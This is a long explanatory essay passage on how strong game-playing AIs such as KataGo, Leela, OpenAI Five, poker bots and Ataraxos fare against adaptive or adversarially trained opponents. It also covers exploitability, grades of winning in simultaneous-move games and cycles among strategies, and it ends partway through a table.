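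They also estimated that an opponent would need a rating of 132 stars (likely range 120–151) to win half of its games against the agent. No human on the ladder had passed 109, so this is an extrapolation. Using only the games against opponents rated 90 or more lowered the estimate to 123 and widened the range to 108–217, which includes ratings that people had already reached.

Draws make Elo harder to interpret in chess. AlphaZero scored 574.5 out of 1,000 against Stockfish, which corresponds to a lead of only 52 Elo points. Without the draws, its 155 wins and 6 losses would correspond to a lead of 565. Silver and colleagues note that the many draws in top-level chess compress the Elo scale compared with shogi and Go.

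All these predictions assume that one number per player is enough. An opponent whose style suits a player's particular weakness will do better than the ratings predict, and in some games A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so no set of ratings fits. Elo is therefore most reliable for opponents who resemble the ones already met, and it doesn't show when a player of modest rating knows one winning line of play.

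### Winning a piece down

In all these matches the two sides started roughly level. When a strong player gives odds by starting without a piece, the basin against real opponents can extend well beyond the forced-win set. If White has no forced win with all its pieces, removing one of its knights is very unlikely to create one, so White has to rely on Black's mistakes, like a player facing 20 stones in the stone game.

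The volunteers behind Leela Chess Zero run several bots on the chess site Lichess that play this way. According to *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*, they added a version that plays without a rook in February 2024. Grandmasters have since tried several of the handicaps:

| Opponent | Leela starts without | Type of game | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hikaru Nakamura | A knight | Blitz | Leela won 14–2 |
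| Hikaru Nakamura | A rook | Blitz | Leela won 9.5–4.5 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | A queen | Bullet | Drawn match |
| An anonymous grandmaster | A knight | 20 minutes plus 5 seconds per move | Leela won 5.5–4.5 |
| Joel Benjamin | A knight | Classical | Benjamin led 4–3 with one game left |

Bullet and blitz games give each player only a few minutes, while classical games last hours. People make fewer mistakes when they have time to think, so a longer time limit changes the opponent class even when the opponent is the same person. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, expected the rook to make more of a difference than it did. Nakamura also had the first move in eight of the 14 games at rook odds. *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* notes that nobody had yet managed even a level score against the knight-odds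 bot, and the anonymous grandmaster's narrow loss was among the best results at that time. Benjamin's lead, which Blass (2025) quotes from January 2025 in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, came in longer games.

The handicaps have grown since then. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (March 2026) describes a $300 prize for the first titled player with a blitz rating over 2500 to finish ahead in 30 consecutive games against a bot that gives up its queen for one of the opponent's knights. That challenge had already closed, and the project was opening another in which Leela plays without its two knights. A contributor to the forum thread *Queen for Knight challenge* thought that players below FIDE master, a title two steps below grandmaster, generally could not win a blitz match against Leela even with an extra queen.

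A program trained only by self-play is poorly prepared for games in which it starts without a knight. Its value estimate *v* predicts the result against a copy of itself, and a copy with an extra knight would nearly always win. Every move therefore gets a value close to −1, and the search can barely distinguish between moves. Sadler (2024), in *GM David Navara*, credits Leela's performance in its March 2024 knight-odds match against Navara, a Czech grandmaster, to a feature called WDL (win, draw, loss) contempt. Contempt is chess programmers' term for assuming that the opponent is the weaker player.

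The assumption changes how a program values a position in which the opponent is to move. A cautious program gives it the value of the opponent's best reply. A program with a model σ of the opponent instead averages over the replies, weighting each by how likely this opponent is to play it:

value = the sum over replies *b* of σ(*b*) × (value after *b*)

In the stone game, with 20 stones on A's turn, every move loses against correct play, so a cautious player has no reason to prefer one. But the choice matters if A knows that the opponent takes one stone 60% of the time, two stones 30% and three stones 10%. If A takes three stones and leaves 17, the correct reply is to take one, so the opponent makes a mistake 40% of the time. If A leaves 18, the correct reply is to take two, and the opponent makes a mistake 70% of the time. If A leaves 19, the correct reply is to take three, and the opponent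 makes a mistake 90% of the time, so A should take one stone. The equivalent for a chess player who is a knight down is to avoid simple positions, where the extra knight wins easily, and head for complicated ones, where people tend to make mistakes.

Training can produce the same preference if the opponent in the training games imitates weaker players. Some games from bad positions then end in wins, and the network learns which positions those wins came from.

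Relying on a model of the opponent does no harm in a position that is lost anyway, but it can lead to worse results elsewhere. Suppose A can choose between a certain draw and a trap that wins if the opponent falls for it and loses if not. If A's model predicts that the opponent will fall for it 80% of the time, the trap has an expected value of 0.6, against 0 for the draw. Against an opponent who sees the trap, its value is −1. Tuning a program to beat weaker players in this way enlarges its basin against them but may shrink it against stronger ones.

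Go programs face the same difficulty when they give a handicap by letting the opponent put extra stones on the board before the game starts. A program that maximizes only its chance of winning rates its moves almost equally when all of them seem to lose. The score term that David Wu added to KataGo helps without any model of the opponent, because it still favors losing by 10 points over losing by 30. A weaker opponent's later mistakes can then turn the smaller deficit into a win.

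Giving odds also leaves a program open to particular lines of play. In *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy*, a Lichess player describes beating the knight-odds bot and later returning to try the version that is missing its other knight. The player had noticed that the bot follows ordinary opening theory, which works well for it when the pawns are locked together, and so chose an old gambit, an opening that gives up material for a quick attack. One such game barely affects the bot's average result, but anyone who reads the article can try the same opening.

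## What happens when the opponent studies the agent?

The Lichess player who beat Leela with an old gambit had first noticed how the bot plays its openings. Other opponents have studied agents much more closely, and some are programs whose only purpose is to beat one particular agent. What such an opponent can find depends on what it knows about the agent and how often it can play against it:

| How the opponent adapts | What it knows | How much play it needs |
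|---|---|---|
| A person repeats a strategy that worked | Games that the person has played or read about | Often only a few games |
| A program trains against a frozen copy of the agent | The agent's response to any position the program tries | About a million games in the best-known case |
| A player adjusts during a match | What the agent has done so far in that match | The match itself, after training against other players |

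### Ten wins in a row against OpenAI Five

Before the Arena, OpenAI knew that its earlier one-on-one Dota 2 bot would lose to clever strategies, but not how vulnerable OpenAI Five was to them. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, OpenAI Five did not learn during the event, so a strategy that beat it once could beat it again.

One team beat OpenAI Five ten times in a row. ONE Esports attributed the streak to consistent split-pushing, in which players spread out to attack towers along different paths and avoid large fights. Berner and colleagues write that OpenAI Five relied heavily on large group battles, so split-pushing probably kept the agent from using its main strength. GamesBeat also reported the streak, along with several of two or three wins. News reports disagree about these shorter streaks, and Berner and colleagues do not list wins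 by team.

If the reports of the long streak are right, one team won ten of the 42 games that OpenAI Five lost. A team with an even chance in each game would win ten in a row about once in a thousand attempts, so this team had very likely found a way to win most of its games. Against such a team, the start of the game is outside OpenAI Five's basin, even though its average win rate is high.

### Learning during the match

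A player who cannot practice against the agent beforehand has to learn from the match itself, as two poker programs from 2026 do. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a network that takes in earlier hands from the session as well as the current one. The network trained against a league of strong versions of itself, deliberately flawed players and its own past versions, so that it would meet many different weaknesses.

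The program in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) plays a series of hands against an unknown opponent. It observes only the public actions and may change its strategy between hands. It uses a 2007 method, the restricted Nash response, to prepare for an imaginary opponent who follows a predicted pattern with probability *p* and otherwise plays freely. With a larger *p*, the program wins more if the prediction is right and risks more if it is wrong.

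A player like this can discover the agent's weaknesses only as the agent plays, so a flaw that appears once in many thousands of games would probably go unnoticed in a short match. An opponent with a copy of the agent can search for the flaw in advance.

### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent, the adversary, to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary could make only legal moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position, as anyone with a copy of the program can, but had no access to its weights. KataGo did not change during the attack.

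The adversary's training resembled AlphaZero's, with two changes. The adversary played against KataGo instead of itself and learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. In its search, it also used KataGo's network instead of its own to choose KataGo's moves. This let it plan against its actual opponent, except that it ignored KataGo's search, which would have taken too much computation to simulate.

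An untrained network loses nearly every game to KataGo and learns little from losing. The researchers first trained it against an early, weak version of KataGo, then moved it to a stronger one each time its win rate passed a threshold, at first 50% and later 75%. By the end, it played against the strongest network with 131,072 simulations per move.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. Training the adversary took only 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. When KataGo was prohibited from passing until its passes could not change the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

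They then repeated the training against the patched program. The second adversary used the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100 graphics processor, about 14% of KataGo's training cost, and played about a million games, under 2% of KataGo's total. It won these shares of its games against the original KataGo, without the patch:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary won |
|---|---|---|
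| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo plays better than any human with a few hundred simulations per move. Ten million take more than an hour on a good home computer. More search makes KataGo harder to beat, but in five positions from lost games it still chose a losing move after a billion simulations.

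The adversary is a poor Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it, and when it played more than 2,300 games on a public server, it ranked at about the level of a beginner. It beats KataGo by leaving a small group of stones that looks lost, so that KataGo surrounds the group with a large ring. The adversary then encircles the ring and captures it. A person who has played for a few months could usually save the ring, but KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

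KataGo often lost from positions it could have won. An expert on the team selected the last winning chance in each of ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 simulations. With 500,000 simulations, KataGo found a winning move in eight of these positions. If the expert was right, KataGo lost from positions inside its own forced-win set to an opponent that could not beat a novice.

### Other programs and human players

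The same adversary, without further training, won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs. These win rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs, and the adversary was still planning its moves as if it were facing KataGo.

The strategy worked better when a human used it. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games and played without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on the Go server KGS, and beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each ran 100,000 simulations per move. He also beat the KGS bot after giving it nine extra stones at the start. Wang and colleagues say a human professional with that advantage would virtually never lose to anyone. Other players have since used similar attacks against several more programs.

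Finding the weakness took the equivalent of years of computing time on one graphics processor, but an expert could then learn to exploit it from a collection of game records. KataGo had been public since 2019 and many enthusiasts and professionals used it, yet to the researchers' knowledge nobody had exploited this weakness before.

Stronger programs are not always safer from a particular attack. As the first adversary specialized in the newest KataGo network, its win rate against an older one fell to about 22%. The second adversary became less successful against one very early network as the adversary trained. The researchers suggest that this network often made unnecessary defensive moves when ahead, some of which happened to save the stones under attack. Improving at ordinary play can therefore remove positions from the basin against a specialized opponent.

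### Three defenses

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the ring attack was already under way. The old adversary then won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network that used only 32 simulations per move. After more training, equivalent to 1,155 days on one V100 GPU, the adversary won 47% of its games when that network used 4,096 simulations per move, and 17.5% of 40 games when it used 100,000.

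Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defense and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They first trained new adversaries against later KataGo networks, which had learned from a larger and more varied set of ring positions. One adversary found a different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. It won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network with 512 simulations, but did much worse when KataGo searched more. Other adversaries found new versions of the ring attack.

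For the second defense, the researchers ran nine rounds of attack and defense. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. With enough search, the final version lost only a few percent of its games to the adversaries it had already faced. It still lost most of its games to a newly trained one. It had also become weaker at ordinary Go and lost 66% of its games to the network it started from.

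The third defense used a different type of network. KataGo's convolutional network builds up its evaluation from small neighborhoods on the board, which might explain why it misjudges long rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. It reached the level of top human players with 32,768 simulations, but it also lost to the ring attack. The cause is therefore more likely to be the self-play training that all these programs share, though the researchers don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

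The next table shows how often the new adversaries won and how much compute their training took, as a share of the compute used to train the defended program. The adversaries' figures include the training of any earlier adversary used as a starting point.

| Defended program | Simulations per move | Training cost of adversary | Adversary won |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
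| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 13% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| After nine rounds | 4,096 | 26% | 59% |
| After nine rounds | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

The transformer's figure is high because it took little compute to train. Adapting the existing adversary to it took even less.

### AlphaStar's league of exploiters

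DeepMind tried to find AlphaStar's exploitable weaknesses during training. Berner and colleagues note that AlphaStar's league contained agents that trained to beat certain subsets of the others. The main agents had to do well against the whole league. Some exploiter agents trained only to beat the current main agents, and others looked for weaknesses that the whole league shared. An exploiter could be a poor all-round player, because its purpose was to produce games the main agents could learn from.

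The league resembles the nine rounds of attack and defense in Go, but with many opponents at once. Wang and colleagues suggest that training with a population of agents may produce more robust programs than self-play, though it takes more computing. Neither they nor Tseng and colleagues tested this. AlphaStar's high rank on the StarCraft II ladder doesn't establish it either, because AlphaStar earned that rank against ordinary players, not against a new exploiter trained on a frozen copy of the final agent.

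### What a failed search for a winning opponent shows

A fixed policy's best response is the opponent that does best against it. In a small game, a computer can find the best response by following every line of play, but large games have too many lines. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) uses search and reinforcement learning to find an approximate best response. Its results converged to the exact value in small games, and its method learned to exploit an AlphaZero agent in large ones. Wang and colleagues report that a later version of this attack won 90% of its Go games against AlphaZero without search and 65% against AlphaZero with 800 simulations.

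Researchers now test agents by training new opponents against them. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) freezes agents from several two-player training methods and trains a new opponent against each. The new opponents eventually won more than half their games against every agent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method called MADRID that looks for settings in which an agent does badly, without training an opponent. This tests a different part of the claim, because an agent's basin can include fewer starting positions than expected, as well as fewer opponents.

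If an adversary wins 97% of 1,000 games, the agent has a weakness, however it was found. If an adversary never wins in 1,000 games, the agent's true rate of loss to that adversary is probably below about 0.3%, but its rate of loss to other opponents could be anything. For example, the patched KataGo won all 1,000 games against the first adversary, then lost 95.7% of its games to the second with 4,096 simulations per move.

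An adversary can fail because its training went badly rather than because the agent is strong. In the nine-round experiment, the adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did poorly against the KataGo versions they trained to beat. The final adversary beat all of those versions, and the researchers concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck in training. Another adversary won only 4% of its games against the final KataGo with 4,096 simulations, while the final adversary won 59%.

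Tseng and colleagues define an agent's training-compute robustness as the smallest amount of computing power needed to train an opponent that beats it at a given rate. Every successful attack sets an upper limit on this amount. The computing power used to train the agent is already an upper limit for a 50% win rate, because anyone who repeats the training should get an equally strong player. Setting a lower limit would require ruling out every possible training method, including ones that nobody has invented.

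A failed search for a winning attack is some evidence of robustness if the same method has succeeded against similar agents. Both studies found that adversarial training increased the computation needed to attack KataGo, and Wang and colleagues think much more of it might make an attack impractical. But these findings concern the computation that known methods need, whereas the proof for checkers covers every legal reply.

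### Removing the agent's moves

All the opponents so far could make only the moves the rules gave them. In *When Actions Disappear*, Kujur (2026) studies an adversary that deletes some of an agent's legal actions before the agent chooses. The adversary must leave at least one action, and a budget limits how many situations it may interfere in. The agent learns by self-play and keeps learning under the restriction, but it doesn't know that anyone is removing its actions.

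Kujur tested this in small poker games and two games played on a grid. In the largest poker game, which has 5,531 distinct situations for the agent, the agent lost 0.09 units per hand without interference, 0.63 when actions were removed at random, and 3.00 when an adversary had learned which actions to remove. In one of the grid games, the agent has to reach a goal while another player tries to intercept it. Permanently removing the "up" move did no harm because the agent found another route, but an adversary that chose which move to remove in each position lowered the agent's average reward from +0.70 to −0.58.

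The agents did not recover with further training. Their failure differs from KataGo's because the adversary changes which positions can be won. In the game with 21 stones, suppose the opponent may delete one of A's moves each turn, as long as one remains. If the opponent always deletes the move that would leave a multiple of four, then even with perfect play A can force a win only from a pile of one stone, instead of from 16 of the 21 piles.

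Kujur points out that methods for computing unbeatable poker strategies assume a fixed game, so they don't defend against an adversary who changes the rules unless someone runs them again on the changed game. Such an adversary does not belong in an opponent class, which contains different ways of playing the same game. A claim about this kind of adversary also has to state the new rules.

### Is KataGo still an optimizing system?

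The attacks can be read as showing that KataGo has no basin against all legal play, or at least none that includes the empty board. Against the second adversary, the empty board is outside the basin for any required win probability above about 3%. Many later positions in which KataGo is far ahead are also outside it, because the adversary steers the game through them.

Nobody can play Go perfectly, so it is unsurprising that some opponent can beat KataGo. Before the attack, one could say that KataGo reliably beat human experts. Now some human experts who have learned the winning strategy can reliably beat the same version. This suggests that KataGo's earlier wins depended on its opponents' ignorance as well as on its skill. The best argument for this reading is that the strategy took relatively little computation to find and was easy to copy.

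Tseng and colleagues make the same criticism by proposing a standard. They call a system human-robust if nobody with ordinary skill could consistently do better by taking over a few decisions at moments picked by an all-knowing observer. KataGo fails this standard because an amateur could capture the small group inside the ring in time. This reverses Daniel Filan's example, because here the stronger player would benefit from having an amateur ready to take over.

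On the other reading, KataGo remains an optimizing system relative to ordinary opponents. Flint allows every basin to have a boundary, and a tree is still an optimizing system even though a person could kill it. Requiring success against all legal play would also erase most differences in skill. KataGo and the adversary each lose nearly every game to somebody, but KataGo beats opponents who would easily beat the adversary. A definition that treated them alike wouldn't capture what people mean when they say a program plays to win.

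The second reading is the better one, but "ordinary opponents" is not a fixed class. Almost none of them knew about the rings before the attack, and many do now. To make a claim about KataGo's basin, one has to specify whether its opponents have a copy of the program, how much computing power they can use and what they already know when they start. Specifying only the computing power is not enough, because an opponent who starts from someone else's adversary or game records benefits from that work without repeating it, just as anyone who hears of the flawed stone-taking player's mistake can exploit it without having to find it.

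## What is the target when good play must be randomised or no strategy beats all others?

Chess and Go have an unbeatable strategy that needs no randomness, though nobody knows what it is. In rock-paper-scissors, however, both players choose at the same time and every choice loses to another, so neither player can force a win or even a draw. Each player's forced-win set contains only the rounds that player has already won.

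### A guaranteed average

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock loses every round to an opponent who has noticed the pattern. Choosing each move with equal probability gives equal chances of a win, a draw and a loss whatever the opponent does, so the average score is zero if a win scores +1 and a loss −1. Every other strategy has a negative average against some reply, so zero is the highest average that a player can guarantee.

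Let *u*(π, σ) be A's expected score when A follows π and the opponent follows σ. The largest average that A can guarantee is called the minimax value:

*v* = max over π of min over σ of *u*(π, σ)

A's best policy guarantees it an average payoff of *v*, even if the opponent replies in the way that hurts A most. In 1928 John von Neumann proved that in a finite two-player zero-sum game where both players may randomize, the opponent also has a strategy that holds A to an average of at most *v*. When both players use these strategies, neither can gain by changing alone, and game theorists call the pair a Nash equilibrium.

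Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of the guarantee:

exploitability(π) = *v* − min over σ of *u*(π, σ)

Suppose a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always chooses paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 per round. Always choosing rock would gain nothing, and always choosing scissors would lose 0.25. Paper is therefore the best response, and the player's exploitability is 0.25.

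In rock-paper-scissors, the set of won rounds is a poor target because even the unbeatable player wins only a third of rounds. A better target is the set of 1,000-round match records with an average score above −0.05. The unbeatable player reaches it about 97% of the time against any opponent, while the player who favors rock will average about −0.25 against someone who always chooses paper. But the random player who usually serves as the unskilled default also reaches this target, because choosing moves at random is perfect play in this game.

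### Sure, almost-sure and limit-sure winning

When players move at the same time, being certain of reaching a target can mean several things. De Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman use two snowball games to distinguish these meanings in *Concurrent Reachability Games* (2007).

In "left or right", one player throws snowballs at a house with two windows, and the other stands behind one of them. They choose windows at the same time, and the game continues until a snowball hits. If the thrower follows a fixed sequence, an opponent who knows it can always stand behind the other window. If the thrower tosses a coin, each throw hits with probability 1/2, whatever the opponent does. The chance of no hit is about one in a thousand after ten throws and approaches zero as the throws continue, but no number of throws guarantees a hit.

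In "hide or run", a player behind a small hill wants to get home, and the opponent has a single snowball. In each round the player hides or runs while the opponent waits or throws. If the player runs, they get home if the opponent waits and lose if the opponent throws. If the player hides and the opponent throws, the snowball is gone and the player can then get home safely. If the player hides and the opponent waits, they play another round.

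Suppose the player runs with probability *p* in each round. An opponent who plans to throw in round *k* hits only if the player has hidden *k* − 1 times and then runs, which happens with probability

(1 − *p*)^(*k* − 1) · *p*

A player who runs with probability *p* in each round gets home with probability at least 1 − *p*. If the opponent never throws, the player eventually runs and gets home. Running with probability 0.01 therefore guarantees a 99% chance of success, and 0.001 guarantees 99.9%.

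No strategy guarantees 100%. A player who never runs stays behind the hill forever if the opponent keeps waiting. Any other player has a first round in which they might run, and an opponent who throws in that round might hit them.

De Alfaro and colleagues define three grades of winning:

- Sure: the player has a strategy that reaches the target in every possible play of the game.
- Almost sure: the player has a strategy that reaches the target with probability 1 against every opponent.
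- Limit sure: for every ε > 0, however small, the player has a strategy that reaches the target with probability greater than 1 − ε against every opponent.

| Grade | Example | Limit on the number of rounds | Limit on the average number of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | The stone game, starting with 21 stones | Yes | Yes |
| Almost sure, but not sure | Left or right | No | Yes (two with a fair coin) |
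| Limit sure, but not almost sure | Hide or run | No | No |

In hide or run, being more certain of getting home takes longer. Against an opponent who only waits, a player who runs with probability 0.01 each round gets home after 100 rounds on average, and one who runs with probability 0.001 needs 1,000.

Flint's phrase "tends to evolve towards" fits all three grades. This ambiguity doesn't matter for chess and Go, because de Alfaro and colleagues proved that the grades coincide when players take turns and chance plays no part. In such games, the highest probability of winning that a player can guarantee is either 0 or 1. When players move simultaneously, it can lie in between. In a single round of left or right, for example, the highest probability the thrower can guarantee is 1/2.

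A position can also be limit-sure winning even though no single agent wins from it with probability one. Limit-sure winning means that the player can win with a probability as close to one as they wish, but they may need a different policy for each probability, and a trained agent has just one. For example, an agent that runs with probability 0.01 has the hiding place in its basin for every required probability up to 0.99. Another agent can do better, but a suitable opponent can still make any agent fail with some probability.

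Whether a player can be certain of winning also depends on the opponent's memory. If the opponent throws with the same probability in every round, the player can win with probability 1 by hiding until the throw if that probability is above zero, or by running immediately if it is zero. To stop any player from being certain to win, the opponent has to count rounds and become ever less likely to throw. It is enough to throw with probability 1/4 in the first round, 1/8 in the second and so on. A player who always hides then has at least an even chance of waiting forever, and a player who ever runs risks being hit.

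### The same cards, a different value

Hidden information can also make random play necessary, even when players take turns. Kuhn poker, a tiny game devised by the mathematician Harold Kuhn, uses only a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts one chip into the pot and gets one card. The first player bets another chip or passes. After a bet, the second player either folds and gives up the pot, or calls by matching the bet, and then the higher card wins.

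Suppose the second player holds the queen and the first player bets. Folding loses one chip. Calling wins two chips if the first player has the jack and loses two if the first player has the king, so calling is better if the chance of a jack is above 1/4. That chance depends on how often the first player bets with each card, so the better choice can change even when the cards, the pot and the bet are the same. If the first player bets only with the king, calling always loses two chips, so folding is better. If the first player bets with every jack and every king, the chance of a jack is 1/2 and calling breaks even on average, which beats folding.

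In equilibrium, the first player bets with the jack a third as often as with the king. When the second player holds the queen and faces a bet, the chance that the first player has the jack is therefore 1/4, and calling and folding both lose one chip on average. The second player calls a third of the time with the queen, which makes bluffing with the jack no better or worse than passing for the first player. With perfect play by both, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand to the second.

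Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) describe the general problem in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*. In chess, the right move leads to the most valuable position. With hidden information, a move's value also depends on how the players acted earlier and how they would have acted with other hidden cards or pieces, because this determines what each should believe. A player therefore has to choose a policy for an information state, the set of histories that look the same to that player. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* notes that AlphaZero-style search excels when nothing is hidden but cannot minimize exploitability in poker.

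In such games, the basin cannot be a list of good positions, because the same cards can belong in it against one opponent but not another. However, an equilibrium player who takes both seats equally often in two-player poker never loses on average over the deals, whatever the opponent does. This takes skill, unlike in rock-paper-scissors, where choosing uniformly at random is enough. In Leduc poker, which has six cards and two rounds of betting, a best response wins about 2.4 chips per hand from a player who acts at random.

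### How strong are the poker and Stratego programs?

Calculating exploitability exactly is practical only in small games, so researchers have judged the strongest programs mostly by their match results. Libratus, built by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat four top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017. It won an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand over 120,000 hands. The big blind is the larger of the two bets that players must make before the deal. Brown and Sandholm's later program, Pluribus, won an estimated 0.048 big blinds per hand over 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time.

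In the six-player game Pluribus played, an equilibrium strategy no longer ensures that a player breaks even, because the other players' changes of strategy can combine to hurt that player. The evidence for Pluribus is therefore its record against those professionals rather than a minimax value.

Stratego is a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. It has more than 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible private hands in Texas hold'em. DeepMind (2022) trained DeepNash by self-play that steers towards a Nash equilibrium, and the program does not use tree search during play. DeepNash won 84% of its ranked games against expert players on the online platform Gravon, but Sokota and colleagues write that the best humans remained stronger.

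Sokota and colleagues then built Ataraxos, which searches before each move. It samples possible identities for the opponent's hidden pieces from a network trained on its own games. It plays out candidate moves from each sample, using its own policy for both sides, and shifts its policy towards the moves that did best. It then draws its move at random from the adjusted policy. Its estimates of the hidden pieces are therefore accurate for an opponent who plays as it does. The researchers trained the network in a way meant to help it cope with people, who play differently.

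In 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. It won 15, lost one and drew four. The researchers told Niemeijer that the program would not adapt to him, and paid him $100 for each win and $50 for each draw on top of a $1,000 fee. They chose a long match partly to give him time to look for weaknesses. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against people attending the 2025 world championship. A version for the shorter game Barrage Stratego played four 50-game series against three of the top four players and won all four series.

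Ataraxos's match against Niemeijer is better evidence of low exploitability than most public matches because he could study the program as he played, but it isn't proof. According to DeepMind, perfectly unexploitable play would guarantee a win rate of at least 50% in Stratego, so scoring 85%, with draws counted as half wins, also required mistakes from Niemeijer. KataGo had a similar record against people for years before a program trained against it found the ring attack. Repeating Ataraxos's training would produce an equally strong opponent for only a few thousand dollars.

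### Why strategies beat each other in circles

KataGo beats a novice, the novice beats an adversary trained against KataGo, and the adversary beats KataGo. In a cycle like this, as in rock-paper-scissors, which player is strongest depends on how often each opponent appears.

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose that the games people enjoy share a pattern. When strategies are ranked by strength, there are few cycles among the very worst, many in the middle and few again near the top, like the outline of a spinning top. They argue that people keep playing a game if practice lets them beat less experienced players, so skill has to matter. They also argue that people enjoy games with several styles that counter one another, but that differences in style matter less as players improve.

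"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that many games contain very long cycles, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. Suppose each player can send *n* bits of information through moves while either player can still win. Then there are about 2ⁿ strategies that each signal their own number, read the opponent's, and look up in a table which of them should win. The designated loser then loses on purpose. The table can contain any pattern, including a cycle through all the strategies. Tic-tac-toe players can send 5.58 bits, enough for a cycle of 47 strategies. Go allows at least 1,000 bits, so it contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies.

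No sensible person would play any of these strategies, so the proof supports the claim about cycles at middling skill but not the claim about the narrow top, for which Czarnecki and colleagues rely on experiments. For each of several small games, they created about 1,000 agents from two standard search methods, varying how deeply the agents searched and adding some that tried to lose. They played all the agents against each other, found the mixture that no other agent could beat on average, removed its members as the top group, and repeated this with the rest. The groups were largest at middling strength and smallest among the strongest and weakest agents. DeepMind's trained StarCraft II agents showed the same pattern.

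This evidence fits the hypothesis, but the shape at the top is partly guaranteed, because a deep search plays a small game like tic-tac-toe perfectly, and a player who never loses cannot belong to a cycle. The pattern also depends on the game. In Blotto, where players secretly divide their troops among several battlefields, the groups kept growing with skill, because stronger players have to mix more ways of dividing their troops.

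KataGo's cycle shows that a superhuman program may still be far from the narrow top, because its record against people doesn't measure how close it is. The cycle is compatible with the hypothesis, which ranks groups of strategies by their average results and so allows a weak specialist to beat a particular strong player. But this ranking doesn't protect an agent from a specialist trained to beat it.

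### Self-play that never settles

Cycles also affect training. If a program learns rock-paper-scissors by replacing itself with the best response to its latest version, starting with rock, it moves to paper, then scissors, then back to rock. Every version beats the one before in every round, so the program appears to improve constantly, yet the fourth version is the same as the first. This training behaves like Flint's satellite, circling the unbeatable strategy without approaching it.

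If each new version instead trains against the average of all past versions, that average approaches the unbeatable strategy, although each new version still picks a single move. Czarnecki and colleagues tested a related method that keeps a population of agents and repeatedly replaces the oldest with the weakest agent that can beat the population on average. Small populations cycled in nearly every game. Above a certain size, the population reached the strongest strategies in almost all of the real games. In an artificial game built entirely from cycles, no population was large enough to stop the cycling. These results help explain why OpenAI Five played some training games against older versions and why AlphaStar trained in a league.

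Ataraxos uses another remedy, which Sokota and colleagues call damping. Training penalizes the policy for changing too quickly and for straying too far from random play, and both penalties are adjusted so that learning is fast at first and careful later. When the researchers relaxed the penalty for straying from random play too soon, the program improved rapidly but then became predictable, stopped learning and was often easy to exploit. In Generals.io, Straka and colleagues found that keeping a running average of the network's parameters over recent training produced a network that consistently played better than the latest one.

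### Staying safe or exploiting weak players

An equilibrium player is safe but often wins little from bad opponents. In Kuhn poker, a player who always bets wins one chip per hand from an opponent who always folds, while the equilibrium strategy that *AlphaExploitem* uses for comparison wins only 0.14. Against a cautious player who bets or calls only with the king, that strategy wins nothing on average, while a best response would win 0.25. This is because the equilibrium strategy makes several of the opponent's options equally good, so an opponent who chooses among them in the wrong proportions loses nothing by it.

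To win more than evenly random play would, a player has to take a risk. Suppose A thinks that an opponent in rock-paper-scissors chooses rock half the time and splits the rest equally between paper and scissors. A plays paper with probability *w* and otherwise picks evenly among the three moves. If the guess is right, A gains an average of 0.25*w* per round, but if the opponent always plays scissors, A loses an average of *w* per round. If these are the only two possibilities, A gains on average only when the guess is more than 80% likely to be right.

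AlphaExploitem, the poker program that takes in earlier hands from the session, tries to get more from weak opponents without losing much to strong ones. Its designers tested it against hand-written players with particular faults, such as betting too often or folding too easily. Some had appeared in its training and some were new to it. They then hid the earlier hands from the same trained program to see how much it gained from them. The table gives average winnings in chips per hand, with the average of the best responses to each opponent as an upper limit:

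| Player | Kuhn, familiar opponents | Kuhn, new opponents | Leduc, familiar opponents | Leduc, new opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium strategy | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
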